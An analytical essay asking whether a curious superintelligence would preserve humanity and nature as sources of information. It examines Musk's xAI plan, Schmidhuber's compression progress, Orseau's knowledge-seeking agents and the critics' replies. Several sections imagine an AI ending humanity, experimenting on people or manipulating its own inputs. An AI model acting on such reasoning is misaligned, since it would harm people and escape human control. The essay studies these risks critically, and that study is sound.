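# Would a superintelligence preserve humans and nature as a source of information and novelty?

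## What is the question, and what makes information valuable?

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. If it had the power to decide what happens to Earth, would it keep the planet's diversity (the variety of living people, cultures, species and ecosystems) as a source of data, ideas and surprises that it could not get elsewhere? Some people expect that it would. Elon Musk, for example, thinks a superintelligence would find humanity much more interesting than its absence (Fortune, 2023). Others reply that records, simulations or the machine's own search for ideas would supply the same things with fewer resources.

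The answer depends partly on how far beyond humans the system is. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. Genewein and colleagues also consider, but reject, a stricter definition under which a system is superintelligent once it performs virtually the same alone as with a large group of humans helping. Human thinking would add almost nothing to such a system's performance, so optimists could argue only that humans might still be worth studying. The looser definition leaves open whether human thinking would help. Genewein and colleagues also stress that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, because limits from physics and complexity theory would still apply. There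 would be things it did not know, so information could still be valuable to it.

On the information argument, a superintelligence would keep living things for what it can learn from them. Two other arguments reach the same conclusion and are easy to confuse with this one. The superintelligence might keep living things because it cares about their lives, whether or not it learns anything from them. Or it might keep them because varied systems are more resilient, as when a mixed forest survives a blight that wipes out a single-species plantation.

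An agent that cares about diversity values it terminally, meaning for its own sake. In the information argument, diversity has only instrumental value, meaning the agent wants it because it helps achieve another goal. Much of the argument's appeal is that it seems to require no kindness from the machine, but relying on instrumental value is also a weakness. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warns against depending on such values to keep a powerful system safe. *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) describes an agent that wants only to calculate digits of pi. It cooperates with humans while cooperation yields more digits, and turns on them as soon as it doesn't. Likewise, an agent that keeps a rainforest purely as a source of information could stop preserving it when a better source turned up.

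### Three measures of information

"Information" has several technical meanings, and a machine that sought information would behave very differently depending on which of them it pursued.

Claude Shannon's 1948 measure of information quantifies surprise. If an outcome has probability P, learning that it happened conveys log₂(1/P) bits. That is one bit for a fair coin flip and about 6.6 bits for an event with one chance in a hundred. The average over all the outcomes is the entropy of the source. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004) point out in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* that entropy describes the source, not any particular message. A source that can send only two messages has an entropy of at most one bit, even if each message is a thousand-page book.

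Andrey Kolmogorov wanted to measure the information in an individual object. He thought Shannon's measure suited a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but could not see how to apply it to a novel. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it and then stops. A very short program can print a million zeros, but for a million coin flips there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the list of flips.

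Both measures are highest for pure noise, so they are poorly suited to explaining why a mind would value the living world. Anyone who uses them for that purpose probably has learnable structure in mind, meaning the patterns in an object that an observer can discover and use, as opposed to the detail it can only memorise. Kolmogorov also made a start on this with his "structure function", which divides an object into a structural part and a random part. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) identifies the structural part with the object's meaningful information. But the classical measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power and memory, as *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) notes, and no real learner has either.

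Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build the limit into the definition. Take every program that can assign probabilities to the data X within a fixed time budget. Among these, choose the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the expected number of bits that it takes to write out the data with the program's help. The length of the winning program is the learnable structure, which Finzi and colleagues name epiplexity. The second term is whatever still looks random to an observer with that time budget.

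The measures can give very different results, as a crystal, a recording of static and a rainforest show. To describe a perfect crystal, a program needs only one cell and an instruction to repeat it, and an observer who has seen the cell has nothing more to learn. The best program for predicting static is also tiny, because it just treats every sequence as equally likely, but every bit of the recording remains unpredictable. Predicting a rainforest well would take a much longer program, which would have to contain such things as the common ancestry that makes one beetle's genome a good guide to another's, the chemistry plants use to deter insects, and which animals eat which. The closest example in Finzi and colleagues is photographs of animals, which are rich in learnable structure. Shuffling the pixels keeps the entropy high but destroys that structure.

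| | Surprise (Shannon) | Shortest description (Kolmogorov) | Learnable structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal | Low | Short | Little |
| Random noise | Highest | Longest | Almost none |
| Rainforest | High | Long | A great deal |

So the most complex object need not be the most informative one. An agent that set out to give Earth the longest possible description would do better to vaporise the rainforest than to protect it, since a hot, disordered gas takes more bits to describe than the same atoms in the form of trees. Only learnable structure gives an information-seeking agent a reason to prefer the forest. (Jürgen Schmidhuber's theory of curiosity in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) relies on a similar contrast, with a dark room and a screen of white noise as its two examples of boredom.)

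How much learnable structure something has depends on the observer, though. A pseudorandom number generator stretches a short secret seed into a long sequence. The sequence looks like noise to an observer with limited time and no seed, but an observer with unlimited time could recover the short program behind it. A superintelligence would presumably differ from a human ecologist in what it could recognize as structure and what looked like noise. This could support either side of the debate, because the superintelligence might find patterns in a forest that no human could see, or it might quickly learn all the patterns and have nothing left to learn there.

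Finzi and colleagues add that in a typical dataset the learnable structure is orders of magnitude smaller than the random content. If the same is true of forests, an agent that wanted only the structure could discard most of the detail.

### What a piece of information is worth

Even a great deal of learnable structure can be worthless to a particular agent. Decision theorists therefore value information by what it does for choices. The value of information is the gain in expected utility from learning something before choosing, compared with choosing without it. For an agent that will learn the true state of the world, s, before it picks an action, a, the formula is

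Value of information = E[maxₐ U(a, s)] − maxₐ E[U(a, s)]

The first term is the expectation of the best utility after learning, and the second is the best expected utility before learning. *Using social values in the prioritization of research* credits the idea to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer and lists its uses in conservation, such as deciding when to stop monitoring and start acting.

For example, suppose option A pays 50 for sure, while option B pays 100 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, so B's expected payoff is 40. An agent that knows only this takes A and gets 50. If it could find out in advance what B will pay, it would take B when B pays 100 and A otherwise, for an expected payoff of 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70. Perfect information about B is therefore worth 20 to the agent, and no source can provide information worth more than that for this decision.

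Most sources are imperfect and therefore worth less. Suppose one predicts B's result correctly 80% of the time, whether or not B pays. After a favourable prediction, the chance that B pays is 73%, so the agent takes B. After an unfavourable one, it takes A. The agent's expected payoff is 60, and the source is worth 10. Now suppose the source is right only 60% of the time. A favourable prediction raises the chance that B pays from 40% to 50%, which only makes B as good as A. This source carries some information in Shannon's sense, but it is worth nothing to the agent because it never gives the agent a reason to choose differently.

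The same thing happens in practical work. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which halving pollution from transport would prevent an estimated 375 strokes a year, and a government would adopt the policy only if the figure exceeded 500. Learning that the true figure is 480 would have no value, because the government would still reject the policy, but learning that it is 700 would lead the government to adopt it, for a gain of 200 (700 minus 500).

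The optimists have support from a theorem in decision theory. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a rational agent never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it chooses, and expects to do better unless the same action is best whatever the evidence turns out to be. An agent that looks first can pick the best action for each possible result, instead of one action to cover them all. It can also ignore what it saw, so looking cannot lower its expected payoff. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and traces the idea back to Hosiasson's 1931 paper and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

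However, the theorem covers only evidence that takes no time, effort or resources to acquire, store and process. Evidence from a living planet would require all three. Bostrom observes that an agent may prefer less information for these reasons, or because it already has reliable advice. His example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself to it and then digests part of its own brain.

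Bostrom also points out that the standard formula treats knowledge purely as a means. An agent that wanted knowledge for its own sake would value it beyond its use in making decisions. Somebody might build such an agent, but in his view we can't assume that scientific curiosity comes with intelligence.

### Five conditions

For the optimistic argument to work, all of the following have to be true:

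1. The agent values information enough, whether for its own sake or for the decisions that it improves.
2. Living diversity keeps supplying information that the agent lacks.
3. No cheaper source supplies that information.
4. The value of the information exceeds the opportunity cost, which is what the agent gives up by leaving matter, energy or time in its present use.
5. The form in which the agent keeps diversity is one worth living in.

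The following sections test these conditions in turn. The payoffs from A and B show why the middle three are hard to meet. Once the agent knows what B will pay, a second report on the same question is worth nothing, so a living source must keep providing information about new questions to remain valuable. If the agent has a simulation that is right 80% of the time, a living source that is always right adds only 10, because the simulation already raises the payoff from 50 to 60, and perfect information can raise it only to 70. If the living source costs 12 to maintain, the agent does better without it, although the source would be worth maintaining at that cost if the agent had no simulation.

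The fifth condition is easy to overlook, but an agent could satisfy the other four and still keep living things in a way that nobody would choose. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, a sceptical page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI could learn effectively without anything like curiosity, and that even an AI that valued interesting things would find more interesting uses for the matter in human bodies. It adds that an AI that cared about history might preserve brains in amber, or keep a digital file of how people's atoms used to be arranged.

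An argument with five necessary steps can look stronger than it is. If each condition is 80% likely and independent of the rest, the chance that all five hold is about 33%. The conditions are not independent, though, because an agent that valued information very highly would give up more to get it, but would also have more reason to build something better than a rainforest to learn from. Even if a step fails, a superintelligence might still spare humans and nature out of care or for the sake of resilience.

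## Who argues that a superintelligence would keep us because we are interesting?

Elon Musk is the best-known advocate of this view and has repeated versions of it since he launched the AI company xAI in July 2023. McBride and Metz (2023), in *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*, report that Musk said xAI aimed to build a good artificial general intelligence (an AI able to understand or learn the tasks that humans can) whose overarching purpose would be to understand the universe.

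Musk also presented this purpose as a safety plan. He said that a maximally curious AI would be "pro-humanity from the standpoint that humanity is just much more interesting than not", and that Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars. Scott Alexander quotes these remarks in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Musk preferred curiosity to explicit moral rules because somebody would have to decide whose morality to program, and because he worried that an AI trained to be good might flip into its opposite. Alexander sees little evidence for such flips, and points out that a maximally curious AI could presumably flip as well, into one that prefers moon dust to cities.

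Written out as premises, Musk's 2023 argument is short:

1. The AI wants above all to understand the universe.
2. An AI that wants this prefers a more interesting world to a less interesting one.
3. Earth with humans is more interesting than Earth without them.
4. Therefore the AI prefers a world with humans in it.

Musk was not predicting that any sufficiently intelligent machine would be curious. He proposed to build one that was. Bostrom's warning that curiosity may not come with intelligence is therefore no objection to the plan, but the conclusion covers only AIs that somebody has succeeded in making curious, and it gives no comfort about the others. (Alexander doubts that anyone knows how to do this, and thinks a maximally curious AI would be dangerous anyway.)

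Few people would deny the third premise, but it compares having humans only with not having them. A superintelligence that could rearrange the planet would have many other options, and it would keep humans for being interesting only if none of those options interested it more.

### The exchange with Dwarkesh Patel

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put roughly this objection to Musk in February 2026, and Musk's replies contain the strongest version of his case.

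Musk started from the view that humans will lose control of AI. He expected AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in perhaps five or six years, and he expected human intelligence to eventually make up less than 1% of all intelligence. He thought it foolish to assume people could stay in charge of something so much more intelligent, so the values they gave it were what mattered.

Elon Musk thinks xAI's mission of understanding the universe would give an AI good goals. He argues that an AI must exist and be curious to understand the universe, so an AI with that mission would want intelligence to last and spread. It would also want to know where humanity will go, and Musk infers that it would care about carrying humanity into the future.

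Patel replied that understanding the universe, spreading intelligence and spreading humans looked like separate goals. Musk tried to connect them by arguing that understanding requires intelligence and that intelligence comes in different types, so an AI that wanted to understand more would increase the number of kinds of intelligence as well as the amount of it. Patel objected that humans also try to understand the universe but do not try to extend the range of chimpanzees. Musk answered that humans have at least set up protected zones for chimpanzees.

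Patel also questioned whether a love of truth makes anyone safe. He argued that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union discovered new science, so an AI could presumably be rigorous about physics and still not care about human consciousness. Musk conceded that he was talking about probabilities and that an AI might not keep to its mission. But he said an AI that kept to it would find a future with humanity more interesting than a future with a bunch of rocks.

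Patel asked whether humans were really the most interesting collection of atoms. Musk first answered that they are more interesting than rocks, repeating his weak comparison from 2023. Patel replied that humans were surely less interesting than whatever the AI could turn them into, and asked why it would not prefer the robots Musk expects to colonise most of the galaxy.

Musk's answer to that was much better. Many copies of the same robot add scale but no scope. Eliminating humanity would yield a very small number of extra robots or solar cells, and the AI would lose the information associated with humanity, along with any chance to see how humanity might evolve. In its strongest form the argument now runs:

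1. The AI wants to understand the universe, which includes seeing how the things in it develop.
2. If humanity ended, the AI would lose information that it could not get back.
3. The matter and energy it gained would increase its stock of robots only very slightly.
4. The extra robots would be copies of ones it already had, so they would teach it almost nothing.
5. Therefore eliminating humanity would lose the AI more than it gained.

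Humans now only have to be worth more to the AI than a few more identical robots, even if something more interesting could be made from humans' atoms. Suppose that every doubling of its robots is worth the same to the AI, and that eliminating humanity would give it one extra robot for every million it already had. The gain would be worth about 1.4 millionths as much as a doubling, so even an AI with a very faint interest in humans might value them more than that.

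The fourth premise is the weak one. Patel pointed out that the AI could make a million different varieties of robot. If it can design new kinds whenever it likes, extra resources give it novelty and not just more copies, so humanity has to compete with whatever would replace it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes the same objection in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, asking why an AI that cares about variety wouldn't make the AIs different from one another. Musk did not respond to Patel's point about robots, only to his next question, which was about human control.

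However, Patel's point does not show that the AI would remove anyone. In the future Patel described, humans stay on Earth while the robots get their own star systems. An AI with that much room would have to choose between humans and new robots only if it also wanted Earth.

Mowshowitz also objects to the first premise. Musk sometimes describes an AI that wants to understand the universe and sometimes one that wants to observe interesting things, and these could behave very differently. If an AI only wants to know where humanity will go, the easiest way to settle the question is to end humanity, because a dead civilisation is simple to predict. Musk therefore needs an AI that values making discoveries, not just having no open questions left.

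Even if every premise holds, the AI has a reason to let humanity continue but not necessarily to help it flourish. Musk wants more than survival, and told Patel that he would also instruct Grok, xAI's model, to expand human consciousness, on the grounds that humanity is its "daddy". An AI that adopted this goal as its own would care about humans directly, whether or not it found them interesting.

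### Musk's position later in 2026

Musk repeated the argument to *The Economist* in July. Novak (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview* that Musk forecast humans will no longer be in charge of the world in ten years. According to Cockatoo's machine transcript of the interview, Musk said it would be vanity to think that he could control an AI vastly smarter than himself. He said the most important thing for safety was that it be maximally truth-seeking and curious, and that if it was, "I think it will foster humanity".

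Musk next discussed the subject at length with his biographer, Walter Isaacson, on the first episode of the podcast *The Builders* (Allen, 2026, *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit*). He recorded it on 6 August and it came out on 20 October, according to *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), a Chinese news report by ifeng. In Huxiu's edited Chinese translation, *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), Musk argues that a curious AI would naturally see human civilisation as a valuable example of evolution, and that a humanity spread over several planets would offer it far more information than a dead universe. ifeng reports only that such an AI *might* prefer to see humanity keep developing. That fits the probabilities Musk spoke of in February, whereas Huxiu's "naturally" suggests that survival follows from curiosity.

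Isaacson asked whether staying rich in information was itself a survival strategy. Musk agreed that one could infer this, and extended the idea to the hypothesis that our world is a simulation, arguing that whoever runs simulations would probably shut down the dull ones first. This argument adds little support because it assumes that the simulators share the taste for interesting things that Musk hopes to give an AI, and nobody has evidence about what simulators like.

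Musk also told Isaacson that a superintelligence might have no wish to rule humans, much as people do not usually interfere in the lives of chimpanzees. This prediction of indifference is in tension with the prediction of curiosity, because an indifferent AI would leave humans alone only until it wanted something they were using, while a curious one would have a reason to keep them even when they were slightly in the way.

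On 1 December Musk appeared on *God Coded*, a podcast from *Tablet* magazine. (International Business Times UK's *'To Optimus, We Are the Gods'* (2026) covers the preview.) In Huxiu's edited translation of the interview, *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), Musk gives several reasons for hope that do not depend on humans being interesting. He says that nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is, whereas humans are resilient and well adapted to Earth, so they should remain as a last safeguard. He also likes a proposal he heard years ago at an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico, to give AI the goal of maximising humanity's overall freedom of action. An AI with that goal would value human freedom for its own sake.

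In the December interview, Musk also credits Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* with the insight that the hard part of understanding the universe is knowing what to ask. He thinks people will find the right questions only by expanding the scope and scale of consciousness. If humans think of questions that an AI would miss, they could be useful to any AI seeking answers, whether or not it finds them fascinating. Musk does not make this argument in Huxiu's text, but it would give him a reply to Patel's million varieties of robot, provided that human minds differ from all of them in some useful way.

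### Schmidhuber: fascinated, for a while

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has been making a similar prediction for longer, based on a theory of curiosity. In this theory, observers find something interesting while they are getting better at predicting or summarising it. Schmidhuber has said in talks and interviews that curious AIs will be fascinated by life, and by their own origins in human civilisation, at least as long as they do not fully understand them.

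That last condition makes Schmidhuber's claim more credible than Musk's but less reassuring. Musk gives no reason why the AI's interest in us should last. Schmidhuber accepts that it may not, and expects AIs to pay most of their attention to other AIs in the long run. In a 2017 interview with *The Guardian*, he said that people are mostly interested in other people, and that AIs will be about as interested in us as we are in ants.

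The two predictions are compatible. An AI that is new to the world has a lot to learn from a biosphere that took billions of years to evolve. Later, it has learned most of what it can from living things, while other AIs keep changing and producing things it has not seen. Schmidhuber's theory does not predict how long the first stage would last. That depends on how much there is to learn from living things and how fast the AI learns it.

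Schmidhuber takes some comfort from the fact that people have not set out to exterminate ants. But this example, like Musk's example of chimpanzees, relies on human indifference. That indifference does not protect ants from construction, since builders do not usually check a site for anthills.

### Needing humans, and valuing diversity

In 2012, a thread on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk and other topics, collected arguments that AIs will need humans. An AI that needed human data or ideas would have a reason to preserve people even if it found them tedious. This could apply to an AI with almost any final goal, since better information helps with most goals, and nobody would have to build curiosity into it. But the AI would stop needing humans once it could get the same things more efficiently elsewhere. Bostrom's example of an agent that cooperates only while this gets it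 more digits of pi has the same limitation.

Arend Hintze studies how artificial brains can evolve. In *What an Artificial Intelligence Researcher Fears about AI*, a 2017 article for *The Conversation*, he imagined how he would persuade a superintelligence to keep us around. He would appeal to its compassion, and argue that diversity has value in itself and that the universe is so large that humanity's existence probably makes no difference. But he found it hard to make a compelling case for humanity as a whole, given its wars, inequality and pollution.

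Hintze's appeal works on an AI that already values diversity, or that he could persuade to value it. People sometimes group him with the optimists about information, but he did not say that diversity would teach the AI anything. The remark about the size of the universe is closer to Musk's point about the few extra robots, since both imply that a small amount of goodwill would be enough.

### Lovelock's cooling argument

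James Lovelock also expected superintelligent machines to preserve life, but for a reason unrelated to information. Lovelock proposed the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things and their surroundings together keep Earth habitable. In *Novacene* (2019), he predicted electronic beings that would think about 10,000 times faster than people.

Lovelock argued that electronic beings living on Earth would have a reason to join humans in protecting organic life. The Sun is slowly growing hotter, and living things help keep the planet cool, for example by drawing carbon dioxide out of the air. Electronic beings would also need the planet to stay cool, so he thought a war between them and humans was unlikely.

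Lovelock's argument is stronger than Musk's in one respect, because it doesn't require the machines to be curious. Even if they knew everything about living things, they could still want forests to keep the planet cool. But the argument gives them a reason to preserve only what cools the planet, and forests and ocean algae do that without human help. It also fails if the machines leave Earth or find a better way to cool it, such as a sunshade in orbit.

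### Three different claims

Apart from Lovelock's argument and the appeals to care and resilience, the advocates make three claims about information and variety. The claims are easy to conflate, as Musk has done in a single interview, but each requires something different of the AI.

| Claim | What the AI must want | Who comes closest to making it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest for its own sake | To discover or observe interesting things | Musk in 2023; Schmidhuber | Something more interesting to do with the same resources, or nothing left to learn |
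| Data as a means | Almost any goal that better information serves | Those who argue that AIs will need humans | A cheaper source of the same information |
| Loss of variety at trivial saving | To keep variety, at least slightly | Musk in 2026; Hintze in part | A use for the resources that adds more variety, or complete indifference to variety |

The claim about trivial saving looks the most robust because it assumes so little about the AI, but it isn't sufficient on its own. An AI that placed no value on humans would still take the few extra robots, since a tiny gain is better than none. The AI must have some reason to value keeping humans, whether curiosity, usefulness or care, and that value must outweigh the small gain from the robots.

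## What would a machine that values information for its own sake do with living things?

The most favourable case for living things is an AI that values learning for its own sake, which is roughly what Musk hopes to build. Such an AI could value humans and forests even if they were useful for nothing else. But its behaviour would depend on what it counted as learning. Researchers have defined learning in several ways that are precise enough to show what an agent would do, and small differences between the definitions lead to very different treatment of a living planet.

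### Compression progress

Schmidhuber's definition is compression progress. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, he describes an agent that stores everything it observes, keeps looking for shorter ways to summarise the record, and is rewarded for the bits it saves, so it gets more reward when it learns faster. By the same rule, somebody choosing a song should pick one with patterns they don't know yet but could soon learn. They would learn little from a song they have just heard ten times, which they can already predict, or from one so strange that they can't find a pattern in it.

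The agent gets no reward for studying random noise or a subject it has mastered, because in both cases its predictions can't improve. It even stops studying things it could still learn about if it could learn something else with less effort. Whether it studies a rainforest therefore depends on what else it could study.

To see how quickly interest can fade, suppose an AI watches a coral reef and predicts each new observation. Some of its error comes from chance, and study can't remove it. The rest is learnable and shrinks to 3/√n bits after n observations.

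| Observations so far | Learnable error left (bits) | Fall in error from one more observation (bits) | Bits this saves on the whole record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.0015 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.0000015 | 0.015 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.0000000015 | 0.0015 |

From one row to the next, the learnable error falls tenfold, but the rate of improvement falls a thousandfold. After 10,000 observations, the AI can improve its predictions by only another 0.03 bits, however long it keeps watching. The last column is closer to Schmidhuber's measure and gives the reef a higher value, because a better predictor also shortens the summary of everything the AI has already seen. Even so, an observation is worth only a tenth as much after 10,000 observations as after 100, and a first observation of a new subject with the same learning curve would be worth more than either.

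A real reef changes, though. Suppose that after every 10,000 observations it changes so thoroughly that the AI has to start learning again. The error jumps back to 3 bits and then falls to 0.03, so each change brings 2.97 bits of improvement, or about 0.0003 bits per observation. That is about 200 times the rate for an unchanging reef after 10,000 observations, and it never declines. The jumps don't reduce the AI's reward, because it is rewarded for better summaries of data it already has and isn't penalized when new data are hard to predict. If each change only brought the error back to 0.3 bits, the AI would get about a tenth as much reward.

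So a source that keeps changing can stay interesting forever. But the AI's reward depends much more on how often the reef changes than on how closely the AI watches. Making a million observations between changes instead of 10,000 would raise the improvement in its predictions only from 2.97 to 2.997 bits per change. A fast AI might therefore visit occasionally, learn what was new and spend the rest of its time elsewhere. It would visit human cultures more often than most wild species, because cultures change faster.

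The AI could also speed up the changes itself by heating the water or introducing a new predator, which would give it something to learn much sooner than waiting for evolution would. This has a limit, because a reef that changed completely with every observation would be noise. Still, an AI with this kind of curiosity has reason to disrupt the reef as well as to keep it. And since it stores all its data, it could go on finding patterns in old recordings after the reef was gone.

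### Knowledge-seeking agents

Laurent Orseau approached the problem from the theory of ideal agents, which have unlimited computing power. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposed an agent whose only goal is to explore its world completely. It considers every world that it might be in, gives each one a weight (larger for simpler worlds), and changes the weights as it makes observations. Its overall probability for an observation e is

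ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) × ν(e)

where ν is a possible world, w(ν) is that world's weight, and ν(e) is the chance of seeing e in it. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, set out the utility functions of this agent and its successor side by side:

- **Surprise-seeking agent (2011):** log₂ 1/ξ(e)
- **Information-seeking agent (2013):** H(w) before seeing e − H(w) after seeing e

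H(w) is the entropy of the weights, which measures how unsure the agent is about which world it is in. (Orseau's 2011 work also includes a version with the utility −ξ(e), which likewise favours improbable observations.)

A coin toss shows the difference between surprise and information. Suppose an agent knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails, and thinks the two equally likely. The first toss gives it 1 bit of surprise and 1 bit of information, because it now knows which coin it has. Later tosses give it neither. If the agent knows instead that the coin is fair, it has nothing left to learn about the coin. Every toss then gives it 1 bit of surprise but no information, so a surprise-seeking agent would keep tossing the coin forever.

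In a world without randomness, the two goals work equally well, because ignorance is then the only cause of surprise. But in a random world, noise distracts the surprise-seeking agent from working out which world it is in (Leike and Hutter, 2015, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*). Orseau had acknowledged this problem in an interview, saying that his 2011 agent might stare at a detuned television for ever (Muehlhauser, 2013, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*). *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) shows that the information-seeking agent avoids the problem because it does not treat noise as information, and that it learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take.

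Aslanides and colleagues ran approximate versions of these agents in small mazes. One maze contained a machine that paid out at random, 75% of the time, and the agents knew everything about the maze except where the machine was. Once the surprise-seeking agents found it, they stayed beside it, because its payouts were the only unpredictable thing left. The information-seeking agent had nothing more to learn and wandered at random. When the agents also had to learn the layout of the maze, the information-seeking agent explored far more than the others. In one run it ignored the payouts and covered over 90% of the maze.

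The random wandering is a bad sign for living things. An information-seeking AI that had learned all it could from a forest would have no reason to protect it, though it would not be hostile to it. But a forest would take much longer to learn than a small maze, and might change in the meantime.

These agents also help answer Mowshowitz's worry that an AI might end humanity to settle the question of where humanity will go. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) gave several ideal agents a "delusion box", which lets an agent alter its own inputs. They argue that an agent whose goal is to predict correctly would use the box to feed itself a predictable sequence. A knowledge-seeking agent would not keep using the box. As Orseau explained to Muehlhauser, an agent cannot put new knowledge into the world, because it already knows what it would put there.

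Orseau added that a knowledge-seeking agent places no value on falling into a trap where it would observe the same thing whatever it did, even though it could then predict perfectly. A dead Earth would be something like a small trap of this kind, so an information-seeking AI has some reason not to create one while it can still learn from a living Earth.

### The noisy television

Practical curious agents have the same trouble with noise. Schmidhuber's first design, in 1990, rewarded an agent for its prediction errors, on the assumption that large errors meant it was about to learn something. According to *Driven by Compression Progress*, he pointed out in 1991 that such an agent would concentrate on noise, or on anything else too hard for it, and he rewarded improvement in its predictions instead.

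Many later researchers used prediction error anyway, because it often works well. For *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda and colleagues put a noisy television in a maze with agents that earned reward for failing to predict what came next. The television drastically slowed their learning, although in long runs some agents learned to reach the maze's reward consistently. The television slowed even one type of agent that paid attention only to things its actions could affect. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that this agent had a remote control, so its actions did affect the television.

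Burda and colleagues also warn that an orderly process can cause the same problem if the agent learns badly or sees only part of what is going on. A superintelligence would be harder to trap this way, but it could still be trapped.

Newer designs are meant to reward novelty but not noise. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) gives the agent's predictor a summary of the unpredictable part of each outcome after it happens, and rewards the agent only for the remaining error. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) rewards cumulative improvement in prediction, much as Schmidhuber proposed in 1991. It tests this on a 30 × 30 grid where half the cells show fresh random images, and the agent starts on the noisy side.

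A designer could probably use one of these methods to avoid building an AI that preferred static to rainforests, but the method wouldn't determine what the AI did to the rainforests.

### What curious scientists do to their subjects

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander objects that being interesting does not make anyone safe. Many scientists find fruit flies fascinating, but this rarely benefits the flies. The definitions above support his objection because none of them includes the subject's welfare, so a society in agony can be as informative as a happy one.

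Curiosity also gives an AI a reason to run experiments. Suppose it wants to know whether a certain fish keeps reefs free of seaweed. Removing the fish from half of the reefs would settle the question, but just watching might not, because reefs with more of the fish may differ in other ways too. Alexander imagines an AI experimenting on people, with half of humanity flourishing and the other half suffering as a control group.

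The information-seeking agent eventually learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take, so a superintelligence with a good enough model of people might not need to experiment on them. But it would have to build that model first, and experiments may be the fastest way. An AI that planned ahead would ration its subjects to keep some for later questions, but experimenting on even one person in a hundred would mean experimenting on about 80 million people.

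Alexander next objects that interest runs out. Scientists have built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen. Once they knew, they went back to other experiments, such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown. An optimist could reply that societies keep changing, so an AI that knew how people flourish in 2030 might not know how they would flourish in 2130. This reply only half convinces me as a defence of flourishing, because societies in war or famine also change, often faster.

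 This makes the reply a better defence of human survival than of human happiness.

Other beings might also be more interesting than humans. Alexander asks whether the AI, after a thousand years of studying people, would replace them with intelligent lizards. He adds that it might not share our sense of what is interesting about us. If fingerprints turned out to be the hardest part of a human to predict, and cuisine followed simply from a few taste receptors, the AI might grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everyone sludge. (He also expects it to scan people and study simulations of them.)

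### The symmetry argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more general version of the argument about lizards in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an AI that loves symmetry. It could rearrange the atoms in human bodies into something much more symmetrical, and build factories that make wheels more efficiently than humans do. The rough symmetry of human bodies and the many wheels humans make would therefore not be good reasons for the AI to treasure humans.

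Suppose the AI had an odd idea of symmetry on which humans scored highest. It still would not want the humans alive now, because it could clone the most symmetrical one or engineer better ones. It would also have no reason to let them live freely, just as a farmer who cares only about eggs has no reason to let hens roam. Yudkowsky and Soares think the same argument applies to truth and beauty, and they apply it to xAI's plan by name. They chose symmetry because it sounds less appealing than truth or beauty, which makes the gap in the reasoning easier to see.

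*Taking the AI's Perspective*, another page on the site, describes devices that would rival humans as a source of reward for Schmidhuber's agent. Each device produces complicated output from a simple seed and then reveals the seed. Yudkowsky put this to Schmidhuber after a talk in 2009. Suppose a device turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits that look random. When it reveals the seed, the agent can replace the million bits in its record with the seed and a short program, saving nearly a million bits. The agent can then do the same with the next device, and a human conversation is unlikely to save it as many bits.

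The devices work less well on the information-seeking agent. If the agent chose the seed itself, it would already know what it was. If it let a randomising machine that it fully understood choose the seed, the result would be noise, for which it gets no reward. So the devices are a serious problem for compression progress but not for every definition of curiosity. The symmetry argument doesn't depend on them, though, so an information-seeking AI could still prefer a new kind of mind, or a large physics experiment, to the people it has already studied.

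### Would a taste for variety help?

The symmetry argument assumes that the AI puts all its resources into whatever scores highest. An AI that valued variety, with diminishing returns to each kind of thing, would spread them out. Suppose that it values each kind at

interest × √resources

and adds up the results. It then does best by dividing its resources in proportion to the square of each kind's interest. If there were only humans and one type of robot, and the robots were ten times as interesting, the robots would get 100 times as much as the humans. Humans would get about 1%, whereas an AI without diminishing returns would give them nothing.

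This answers the lizard objection well, because humans no longer have to be the most interesting option. It also helps with fading interest if the AI wants many kinds of things to *exist*. An AI that only wants to learn from them has no further use for a kind it understands completely. But wanting them to exist goes beyond curiosity, and somebody would have to build that preference in.

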